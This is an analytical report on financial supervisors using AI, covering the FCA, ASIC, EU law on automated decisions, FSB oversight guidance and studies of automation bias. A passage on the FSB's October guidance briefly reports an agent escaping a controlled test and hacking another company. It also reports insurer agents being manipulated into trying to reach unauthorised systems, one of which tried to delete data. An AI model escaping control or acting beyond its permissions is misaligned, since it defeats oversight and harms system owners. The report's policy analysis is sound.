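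AI could also strengthen the separation. A senior official with an hour for a 900-page file currently depends on the case officer's memo. With a good search tool, the official could find the original loan agreement in seconds and check whether the memo describes it fairly. This works best if the search tool is independent of the system that drafted the recommendation and the official sees the evidence before the recommendation. The FCA could also use a second model to make the strongest case for the applicant. Competing models can miss the same problems, so this could only supplement a person's reading of the key documents.

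Contested disciplinary cases have more protection because the committee hears from the firm directly. The Act also generally entitles the firm to see the material the FCA relied on and other material that might undermine the decision. If an AI system produced three drafts and one advised against a penalty, the firm could well be entitled to see that draft. The FCA would need to keep such drafts, including those staff rejected.

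### The Mills Review's spectrum of autonomy

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (2026) drew on 140 written submissions and described five levels of autonomy, each named after the human's remaining role. The levels come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng and colleagues, and Mills uses them mainly to discuss firms and their customers. The last column below applies them to the pension adviser's application, using invented examples.

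| Level | Human role | Division of work | An application for authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | The case officer asks AI to find the company's income forecast |
| 2 | Collaborator | Human and AI work together | They draft questions for the company |
| 3 | Consultant | AI recommends and the human decides | AI proposes refusal, with reasons |
| 4 | Approver | AI prepares an action and the human authorises it | AI writes the warning notice and an official signs it |
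| 5 | Observer | AI acts within set limits and the human monitors | AI approves simple applications and an official checks a monthly sample |

Mills also recommends that the FCA itself develop AI to levels 3 and 4 but not level 5. Human supervisors would stay responsible for key decisions, including those on intervention and enforcement. The FCA's board has to decide whether to adopt the recommendation, although the FCA indicated at the launch that it expects to move in this direction, according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*.

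Levels 3 and 4 look alike legally, since a person makes the decision in both, but they could lead officials to behave differently. An official who has to write a justification from a list of arguments may discover while writing that the evidence is thin, whereas one who receives a finished warning notice only has to sign it. Experiments on human approval, discussed later, help to show how much this difference matters.

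The boundary between the levels is also less clear than it appears in the table. Mills mainly describes level 3 as AI recommending and the human deciding, but an accompanying diagram shows AI leading while the human gives guidance. These allocate decision authority differently, and for a refusal only the first fits section 395. Another passage says that the regulator should move towards "AI as Approver", which taken literally would reverse the roles at level 4. The detailed recommendation leaves little doubt that Mills wants people to approve decisions, but the FCA would need more precise wording in its procedures.

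Mills assesses how the spectrum fits with the Senior Managers Regime for firms, under which named executives must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the areas they run. The Review finds that the regime works well at levels 1 to 3. At level 4 accountability remains clear but oversight becomes harder, and at level 5 a firm may struggle to show that any human had meaningful control. The FCA would therefore be using AI in its own work up to the level where Mills expects firms' difficulties to begin. That may be reasonable for routine requests for information, but it is harder to justify for refusals, where the time saved on drafting is small compared with what the applicant stands to lose.

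Some of the tasks that Mills recommends also resemble level 5. Agents would continuously monitor firms and pass "outliers or exceptions" to supervisors, so software would decide which firms not to mention. The Review would also let the FCA automate routine, lower-risk processes. Supervisory agents would exchange information with firms' agents, and the Review does not include that exchange in the engagement for which human supervisors stay responsible. An FCA agent could ask a firm's agent for complaint figures, judge the reply satisfactory and close the matter without anyone at either organisation knowing. Each such step may be minor, but together they determine what evidence reaches an official. The FCA could therefore operate partly at level 5 even with people in charge of every formal decision.

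Each step of a case could sensibly have its own level on the spectrum. Finding a document could be level 1 and sending a standard reminder level 5. A decision to refuse would stay at level 3, with an official who has read the main documents. Closing a market-abuse alert belongs somewhere in between, perhaps with officials reopening a random sample of the alerts AI has closed.

### Test results

The FCA described the testing of its document review as successful but did not give the number of files, the error rate or the time saved. The number of files matters because a small test can miss errors. If the software misses an important fact in one file out of 50, a test on 20 files would show no such error about two-thirds of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). The FCA would need to test about 150 files to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Someone would also have to read every test file independently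 to know what the software had missed.

Faster decisions would be weak evidence that the software works. The Act has long allowed six months to decide a complete application and 12 months for an incomplete one. In 2025 the FCA adopted targets of four and ten months, so it was already trying to speed up by other means. The work programme also includes simpler digital forms, which should shorten cases with or without AI. To separate the effects, the FCA could randomly assign similar applications to case officers with and without the tool, then compare the time taken and the mistakes made. It should include approvals and follow those firms for several years, since a wrong approval may take that long to show.

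Consistency is also worth measuring. Rathi hopes for "faster, more consistent decisions", and software that applies one checklist to every file could help prevent two officials from treating the same gap differently. But Mills warns that models may give different answers to similar questions when the wording or settings change, and that their performance can drift as the world changes. The FCA could test sensitivity to wording with little effort by submitting the same application ten times with trivial changes, such as a different company name.

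### Criticism and the FCA's reply

Members of Parliament have criticised the FCA's approach to AI, mainly for its oversight of firms. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said it was not confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI-related incident, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*. The committee also asked the FCA for more guidance on how its rules apply to AI, as Linklaters' *UK FCA opens review into long term impact of AI* reported.

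The FCA has kept its existing rules and explained them better. *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, and *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, adds expectations for AI agents. Rathi defends relying less on new rules by arguing that legislation "will never keep up" with the technology. This is a fair point about detailed technical rules, but the FCA still needs to tell people what counts as adequate checking. Its own case officers need the same guidance, so it could also publish examples for them, such as which documents an official must open before recommending refusal.

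Industry has been more supportive. Firms that responded to Mills mostly wanted the current framework clarified, not replaced. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, questioned whether supervisory capacity can keep pace with the technology. The FCA's budget makes this a real concern, because the FCA has kept its planned headcount flat and staff account for about two-thirds of its costs. AI may be the only way for the same number of people to handle more cases, but they must also find time to check its work. Checking will be the first thing to suffer if the FCA treats every hour that AI saves as capacity for new cases.

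In November the FCA reminded firms using agentic AI that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported. Mills says the FCA's own AI must meet the expectations the regulator places on firms, including explainability, auditability and appropriate human oversight.

Firms and the FCA face very different consequences for failing to meet these standards. The FCA can fine a firm or ban a manager. The Senior Managers Regime does not legally bind the FCA, although the FCA has published a similar account of its own executives' responsibilities. The Act also protects the FCA from paying damages for mistakes in its official work, unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. A company that loses a year's business because an official trusted a faulty summary can win at the Tribunal and still receive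 no compensation for the lost year. It can complain to an independent commissioner, who may recommend a payment, but the FCA can refuse to pay.

This immunity predates AI and exists for good reasons, since a regulator that feared lawsuits might hesitate to stop a dangerous firm. But the threat of having to pay compensation will therefore do little to make the FCA check its software carefully. Publishing error rates and naming the executive responsible for each AI system would restore some of that pressure.

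## The law on decisions made by computer: Australia and the European Union

When a supervisor's software issues a refusal or an approval, the recipient needs to know whether it is legally the authority's decision. In Australia, parliament can pass a statute that treats a program's output as the authority's own decision. Without such a statute, a computer-generated letter may not legally be a decision. European Union (EU) law assumes that software can make decisions, and restricts those made about individuals without meaningful human involvement. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has extended that restriction to some outputs that appear to be only advice.

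### What ASIC may automate

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies, markets and financial services, and keeps the national register of business names. Section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) allows ASIC to use computer programs to make any decision it can make under the Act, except a review of an earlier decision. The Act treats the program's decision as ASIC's own. ASIC must control the program, but the section does not limit the program to simple rules or exclude AI.

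| Decision about a business name | What ASIC has to establish | Staff who may decide for ASIC | May a program decide? | Can the business ask for an internal review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to register it | The name or the applicant does not qualify | Staff with suitable expertise | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel it because the owner is disqualified | The disqualification rules apply to the owner | Staff with suitable expertise | Yes | No |
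| Cancel it because the business is not trading | No trading for three months and no exceptional circumstances | Senior staff only | Yes | Yes |
| Decide an internal review | Whether the earlier decision was right | Staff with suitable expertise | No | No, but a tribunal can review the result |

In the third row, only senior staff may cancel a name on the ground that the business has stopped trading, presumably because recognising exceptional circumstances takes judgement. Oddly, a program may also make this decision, and the Act sets no standard for the program.

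The damage from a mistake is usually small, because ASIC must give 28 days' notice before it cancels a name, and the business can keep using the name for at least four months afterwards. The second row is more worrying, because if a program confuses two people and cancels the wrong one's registration, an owner who misses the notice would probably have to go to court. Like the FCA, ASIC does not pay damages for mistakes made in good faith.

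Parliament added similar powers to the laws on business names, companies and consumer credit through an amending Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2020). The powers belong to a "Registrar", a government body that the minister appoints. Under the business names law, the Registrar may replace a computer-assisted decision that it finds to be incorrect, a power that section 66 does not give ASIC. The equivalent section of the *Corporations Act 2001* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) appears alongside the rules on director identification numbers. A program could therefore help to issue a bank director's number, but issuing it involves no judgement about whether the person should run a bank.

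Section 66 does not cover ASIC's more significant decisions under other Acts, such as licensing a financial adviser. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, advises caution about automating such decisions. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) lists granting a licence and deciding whether someone is "a fit and proper person" as typical examples of judgement. A government agency that wants to automate them should first consult the Attorney-General's Department. OPC also expects a new statute to name who is ultimately responsible, usually a minister, a senior official or the authority itself. Section 66 makes ASIC itself responsible, so the public cannot tell from the Act which person at ASIC is accountable for the program.

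The *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), updated in February 2026, describes a cautious approach. AI may recommend a decision to a human decision-maker, and a person reviews or oversees its use before ASIC acts. But a statement about AI may leave out ordinary software. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) found one regulator that had published a similar assurance while a program calculated fees in its online portal. According to OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, 64 federal statutes allow automated decisions at 23 agencies. Only four of those agencies disclosed that they used the power, and none of the four is a financial regulator. The others may not be using it, but outsiders have no easy way to check.

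### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The official handling the request had the power to cancel it but wrongly believed that such a large sum needed a senior colleague's approval. During a telephone call about paying the debt, Pintarich asked the official to put the arrangement in writing for the bank.

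The official keyed information into a template, and a computer system produced and sent a letter that he never read. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. This was only slightly more than the unpaid tax. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him the money, and he paid on time. The tax office then told him that it was still considering the interest, and eventually cancelled only part of it.

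Pintarich argued that the letter had already cancelled the rest, so the office could not decide again. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority agreed with his reading of the letter but held that a decision to cancel interest requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The official had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about cancelling the interest. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

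Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static" when technology has changed how authorities decide, and gave section 66 as an example. He would have asked whether the official was following the agency's normal practice and whether outsiders would understand the letter as a decision. An official who dictates a letter and signs it unread is bound by its contents, and Kerr saw no difference between that situation and this one. He also found it artificial for the tax office to stand by the payment deadline in the letter while disowning the rest. He added that the bank may have made a loan it would otherwise have refused.

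The majority were reasonably concerned that a typing error could cost the public A$300,000, when the statute allows the office to cancel interest only for particular reasons and nobody had considered whether they applied. But their rule makes the person least able to detect the error bear the loss. Kerr's approach would give the authority a reason to check its letters before sending them. His doubt that such cases would remain rare also looks better founded now that an LLM can draft a complete decision, with reasons, for an official to send unread.

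### Relying on an automated letter

Pintarich failed to get the case heard by the High Court, Australia's highest court. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* warned that the tax office could make the same argument about other automated letters. Financial firms face a similar risk. Suppose a regulator's system emails a fund manager permission to launch a product, and the manager spends A$2 million on the launch. If a provision like section 66 covers the decision, the permission should stand even though no official thought about it. Otherwise the regulator may be able to use evidence about its own staff, which the manager has never seen, to show that nobody had reached a conclusion.

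The manager can reduce the risk by asking a named official to confirm that they considered and granted the application. Another automated email would not help. Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on (estoppel). He raised both arguments too late for the court to decide them, so a firm could still try them. Estoppel would be difficult, because Australian courts are reluctant to let it stop an authority from using a statutory power.

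The same reasoning could help a firm that receives an automated refusal, since it could argue that its application is still open. But this may be of little benefit if it leaves the firm with no decision to appeal.

The test in *Pintarich* is also easy to satisfy. The majority required someone to reach a conclusion, but not to think hard about it, so an official who spends ten seconds accepting an AI recommendation still meets the test.

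### Robodebt and the slow reform of Australian law

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, had a different legal defect. It took people's annual earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the year, and treated any mismatch with their reported income as a sign of debt. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they properly received benefits. AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) reports that more than 450,000 people had wrong or inflated debts.

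The OAIC points out that social security law had allowed computer programs to make decisions since 2001. That permission did not make the calculation lawful, because the law required the department to work out people's actual income for each fortnight. Section 66 has the same limit. It can turn a program's output into ASIC's decision, but a court can still find that decision unlawful.

Responsibility fell mostly on the state. In 2023 a royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, found that the scheme was unlawful. It also found that some officials and agencies had tried to mislead the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government (iTnews, *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*). In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could not penalise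 those who had left. Taxpayers paid about A$2 billion, according to Santow and Sacher (2026).

iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. One was to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review, plain explanations and published algorithms. The framework still does not exist, but in September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create one. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require agencies to disclose automation, let humans override high-risk decisions and provide a fast review. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reported that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own version.

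Meanwhile, automation has continued. Kate Chaney describes an algorithm that decided older people's care funding for most of a year, with no human able to override it. In June, Santow and Sacher criticised a disability insurance bill that would allow automated decisions with few safeguards. Some newer laws are better, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* gives a 2024 Act on text-message senders as an example.

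From 10 December 2026, a general reform will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people (Hamilton Locke, *Transparency in automated decision-making*). This will help people find out when decisions are automated, but it does not entitle them to a human decision.

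### Article 22 and the rule for EU institutions

The EU goes further than disclosure, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes its approach as more stringent than the Australian reform. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them similarly significantly. The Article has three exceptions:

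- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- The person has explicitly consented.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Neither exception suits a supervisor. A candidate for a bank's board has no contract with the supervisor, and consent means little when refusing it might end the application. A supervisor that wanted software to decide alone would therefore need a law authorising this.

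The GDPR applies to national supervisors. The EU's own institutions, including the European Central Bank (ECB), follow Regulation 2018/1725, whose Article 24 is almost identical to the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. One difference is that only EU law, not national law, can authorise an institution to automate a decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the right would be worth little if one click by an official took a decision outside it. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. European law therefore requires more than the majority did in *Pintarich*, where any genuine conclusion would have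 been enough.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender relied on SCHUFA's information to refuse a loan, the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

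The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The Court was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender could point to the employee who signed the refusal, and the agency could say it had decided nothing. The applicant would have no one to ask for an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score worked. Danielsson and Uthemann predicted that advice would in effect become the decision, and under the ruling the law treats it as the decision in at least some cases.

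The judgment does not define "strongly", and how often officials agree with the software is a poor measure. Suppose software assesses 1,000 prospective directors and recommends refusing 20. Officials who approve the other 980 may have checked each file and found nothing wrong. Their handling of the 20 recommended refusals is better evidence. If they reject all 20 without opening the files, they are clearly drawing strongly on the software, but if they investigate and approve seven, they probably are not.

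A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), makes such a score easier to challenge. The Court held that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must weigh that claim against the person's rights. A supervisor should therefore hesitate to use a model whose results it cannot explain.

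### A bank director and a bank

A refusal has legal effects for a prospective director because it prevents them from taking up the post. A refusal issued by software alone would breach the GDPR or, at the ECB, the parallel rule, unless a law authorised the automated decision. The same is true if an official signs whatever the software proposes. An official who reads the candidate's file, considers the recommendation and feels free to reject it would satisfy both rules.

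The law is harder to apply when an official considers a system's recommendation only briefly and nearly always follows it. *SCHUFA* involved a separate company and a private contract, so it does not directly settle how the law applies within a public authority. It would apply most clearly if the supervisor bought "integrity scores" from an outside vendor, because there might then be no one who could explain a refusal. If the system is built in-house, the candidate can ask the authority for both the decision and the explanation, so the gap in protection that worried the Court is smaller. A court could still reach the same result by finding that the official's involvement was not meaningful. At the ECB, where several people may handle one assessment, the court would have to ask whether any of them had really examined the candidate.

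Automatic approvals are also a problem under Article 22, because permission to join a board has legal effects too and the Article is not limited to unfavourable decisions. In *SCHUFA* the Court read the Article as a prohibition that applies even if the person does not invoke it. A data protection authority could therefore object to a system that approved uncontroversial directors by itself. The British separation rule, by contrast, does not cover approvals.

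A bank has no equivalent protection because the GDPR and the rule for EU institutions cover only natural persons (human beings), since data protection grew out of the individual's right to privacy. If software raised a bank's capital requirement by €500 million, the bank could not rely on Article 22, even though the decision might matter far more than one director's career. It would still have the right to comment on the proposed decision, see its file, receive reasons and go to court. These rights make it harder for an authority to defend an unexplained output, but they do not entitle the bank to a decision by a human.

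The distinction between individuals and companies can be arbitrary for small firms. A financial adviser who trades as an individual can invoke Article 22 if a national regulator's software refuses them a licence. If the same adviser applies through a company, Article 22 does not cover a refusal unless the software also assessed the adviser personally.

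## Requiring human approval: the Financial Stability Board's guidance and the evidence

Under both European law and British procedure, a person is expected to take part in certain decisions, and several authorities promise that a person always will. The usual way to keep that promise is to require a person to approve what the AI proposes. The protection this gives depends on how often that person notices when the AI is wrong.

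### From the June draft to the October guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters. Its consultation draft of 10 June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, contains 12 practices for banks, insurers and other firms adopting AI. The tenth is human oversight. The FSB considers oversight meaningful only if the people doing it have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It describes six common forms of oversight, which a firm can combine. The last column of the table below adds invented examples from a supervisor's work.

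| Form | How it works | Possible use by a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision the AI makes | An official signs each refusal of a bank director |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in periodically or only when necessary | An official sees the files on which the software reports low confidence |
| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people to monitor, and they stay in control | Software alerts a manager when the refusal rate doubles |
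| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | The board lets an agent request documents but not open an investigation |
| Kill switch | People can stop the AI or return its work to staff in stages | Staff take over all licensing files after a faulty update |
| Contestability | People affected can appeal against the output | A rejected adviser asks for a fresh decision |

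Only the first form requires a human to approve everything. The FSB suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim.

Requiring human approval works poorly for AI agents. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* highlighted one reason given in the FSB's draft: an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps before staff can intervene. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* noted that the FSB accepts that people cannot practically monitor agents in real time. It also described a bank whose staff approve every fraud rule that AI proposes. Approval makes sense there because one rule may govern thousands of payments and staff can spend an hour reviewing it.

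For agents, the draft therefore recommended human approval before a high-risk action or a step outside the agent's original scope. For example, a payment above a set value might need two people's consent. Firms would also give each agent its own identifier and record which data and tools it used. As agents became more common, firms would treat them as "synthetic employees" and adapt their staff controls to cover them.

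In July, GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its advice flexible rather than prescriptive. The final version of 15 October nevertheless put more weight on human oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to oversee higher-risk uses more closely. The FSB attributed the change to responses to the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and agents' distinct risks.

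Those risks had become more concrete in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) described a case study from the final report, in which a large life insurer tested its own agents. It found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

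The FSB also dropped the "synthetic employees" suggestion and now says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement. A manager who has watched a new employee handle 50 small cases carefully can reasonably trust them with a larger one, but an agent with the same record may fail on the 51st case because of an odd sentence in a document. Many workplace controls also depend on employees' fear of losing their jobs. Some workplace controls, such as restricting access to confidential files, do work for agents, but only because they limit what the agent can do.

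### What a supervisor could adopt

The guidance is for firms, but it binds neither them nor authorities. The FSB's decisions have no legal force, and it presents the practices as a voluntary menu rather than an international standard. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden still expected the draft to influence supervisory practice. That would affect how supervisors examine banks' AI, but no supervisor has to apply the practices to its own decisions. The FSB is separately consulting on principles to help authorities modernise regulation and supervision, and will hold an online event about them on 15 December.

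Many of the practices would suit a supervisory authority with little change. An authority can give an AI agent only the permissions it needs, keep a record of its steps, and assign monitoring to staff who did not build the agent. The FSB suggests that firms look for staff who approve everything, and an authority can do the same with its officials.

The triggers for approval would need more work, because a bank can define many of them in money but most supervisory actions are not payments. A supervisor would do better to base them on whether an action binds somebody and whether the authority can reverse it. An agent could then send a standard reminder by itself, but it would need approval before suspending a broker. Closing an alert should also require approval, even though it binds nobody, because it may mean that no official ever looks at the evidence.

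The law also limits how far an authority can rely on triggers. A bank may decide that low-risk cases need no human involvement, but an EU supervisor cannot let software alone approve even an uncontroversial director unless legislation allows it. In Britain, a person must take part in every refusal. For these decisions, an authority can therefore use a low risk rating to shorten the human review, but not to skip it.

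A firm's tolerance for error transfers least well to a supervisor. A bank that accepts some mistakes in its fraud checks bears part of the losses, and annoyed customers can move to a competitor. A supervisor's mistakes mainly harm other people, who cannot choose a different supervisor. The supervisor should therefore publish the error rate it considers acceptable and explain why.

### Accountability instead of approval

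Three weeks before the draft appeared, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB questioned whether to keep a human in every loop and suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

There is a good argument for this order of priorities. A firm can comply with an approval rule by paying somebody to click "accept". If a named executive is accountable for the results, the firm has a reason to find the control that works best, which might be a second piece of software and a weekly sample. The FSB's draft is compatible with this view, since it allows machines to do most of the monitoring while firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable. Triggers are also a compromise, because they require approval only at some steps.

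The argument is weaker for an authority's own decisions, because regulators such as the FCA do not face the penalties they can impose on firms. An authority that replaced human approval with "overall accountability" could end up without either approval or accountability. It therefore has more reason than a bank to keep human approval for binding decisions, provided that the approval works.

### How well people catch errors

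Researchers can measure automation bias most easily by planting errors in the machine's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

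Reviewers may find LLMs harder to resist because they give fluent reasons. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from an LLM. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial was small, and part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice, because no group worked without AI. The result still suggests that training alone will not make reviewers reliable.

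*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment, conducted for the European Commission's research service. In it, 1,400 professionals in banking and human resources in Germany and Italy made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from AI. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Discrimination shows up in the pattern of many decisions, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot observe. A supervisor worried that its software rejects too many foreign directors therefore needs to compare refusal rates, however carefully it reviews single files.

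Officials do not necessarily trust software more than they trust colleagues. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants an invented personnel decision and a prediction, telling some that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The civil servants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. Two earlier experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, had the same result. However, the civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, so they may have been unusually wary. The experiments also measured only deference, and an official who defers equally to a junior analyst's memo and an AI summary could miss the errors in both.

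The most encouraging evidence comes from officials doing their real jobs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and found that workers had been more likely to depart from the software's recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when this required a supervisor's permission.

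Unlike the radiologists, the call workers had heard the caller and could search the family's records themselves. That probably explains much of the difference, although the two studies differ in many other ways. An official who has interviewed a prospective director is in a similar position to the call workers, but one who has read only a summary by the same software that made the recommendation is not. None of these studies involved bank supervisors, so their exact percentages may not carry over.

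### Two hundred recommendations a day

Suppose an official reviews 200 AI recommendations a day and 4% of them, or eight, are wrong. If the official catches a quarter of these errors, which is within the range for the radiologists, six wrong decisions take effect each day with the official's approval, or 1,320 over 220 working days.

The official has little chance of doing better, because an eight-hour day without breaks allows only 2.4 minutes for each of the 200 recommendations. With risk-based triggers, the official would review only the high-risk cases. If there are 40 of these, each gets 12 minutes. If the extra time raises the catch rate to 75%, the number of errors caught depends on how many are in those 40 cases.

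| Where the errors are | What the official reviews | High-risk errors that pass | Low-risk errors that pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all cases | All 200 cases | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Spread evenly over all cases | The 40 high-risk cases | 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Half are in high-risk cases | All 200 cases | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Half are in high-risk cases | The 40 high-risk cases | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

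If errors are spread evenly, selective review lets slightly more of them through, but it may still be the better policy. If a high-risk error does ten times as much harm as a low-risk one, selective review cuts total harm by 38%, from 16.8 units a day to 10.4. If half of the errors are in high-risk cases, it reduces both the number of errors that get through and the harm they do.

The gain also depends on the assumed catch rate. At 75%, selective review stops more errors in total only if the high-risk cases contain more than a third of all errors. At 45%, the figure for the most experienced radiologists, those cases would have to contain more than 55%. An authority should therefore measure the catch rate before it relaxes the review of other cases.

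Triggers can also fail when the software does. Software that misses the loan clause in the pension adviser's application may also rate the application as low-risk, so the official never sees it. Reviewing a random sample of low-risk cases would expose some of these mistakes. Ten cases a day would come to 2,200 a year, including about 88 errors if the error rate were 4%.

So far the calculation assumes that the official never overturns a correct recommendation. Of the 200 recommendations reviewed each day, 192 are correct. If the official wrongly overturns 2% of these, the review adds almost four errors and stops only two, so approval makes decisions worse overall. The break-even rate of wrongful overturning is just over 1%, which is a demanding standard for somebody with 2.4 minutes per case.

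An authority cannot judge an official from the approval rate alone, because the differences between good and bad reviewers are small and the authority does not know the true number of errors. In this example, a perfect reviewer would approve 192 recommendations, the one who catches a quarter of the errors would approve 198, and one who never opens a file would approve all 200. A better test is to add recommendations with known errors to the queue and block them from taking effect, as airport security services do when they show screeners images of fake weapons. After 100 planted errors, the authority could estimate the official's catch rate to within about nine percentage points.

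Better software makes this kind of testing more important, because people tend to overlook what they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Something similar may happen to an official whose software improves from eight errors a day to two. Even if the official misses both, only two errors take effect, down from six, so the authority's decisions improve although the official's signature provides less assurance.

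### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that approval rules can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. He found that most assume people can do things the evidence suggests they cannot, such as reliably recognising a bad recommendation. The policies also give governments a reason to adopt flawed systems. A legislature that would reject software known to be wrong in 4% of cases may accept it if promised that an official will check each case. When something goes wrong, the authority and the vendor can blame the official.

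In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges remained free to disregard the score. But a judge who does not know how the score works is poorly placed to tell when to disregard it.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification before the agency went ahead.

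Defenders of human oversight can point to the Allegheny County study, in which officials did notice wrong scores. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that correcting errors is only one of several purposes a human can serve. A human can also slow the process down, treat the affected person with respect, or give them someone to hold accountable. A rejected director may reasonably want to speak to a person even if that person is no better than the software at finding mistakes. But an authority that keeps a human for this reason should say so, and should not count the human as a safety check.

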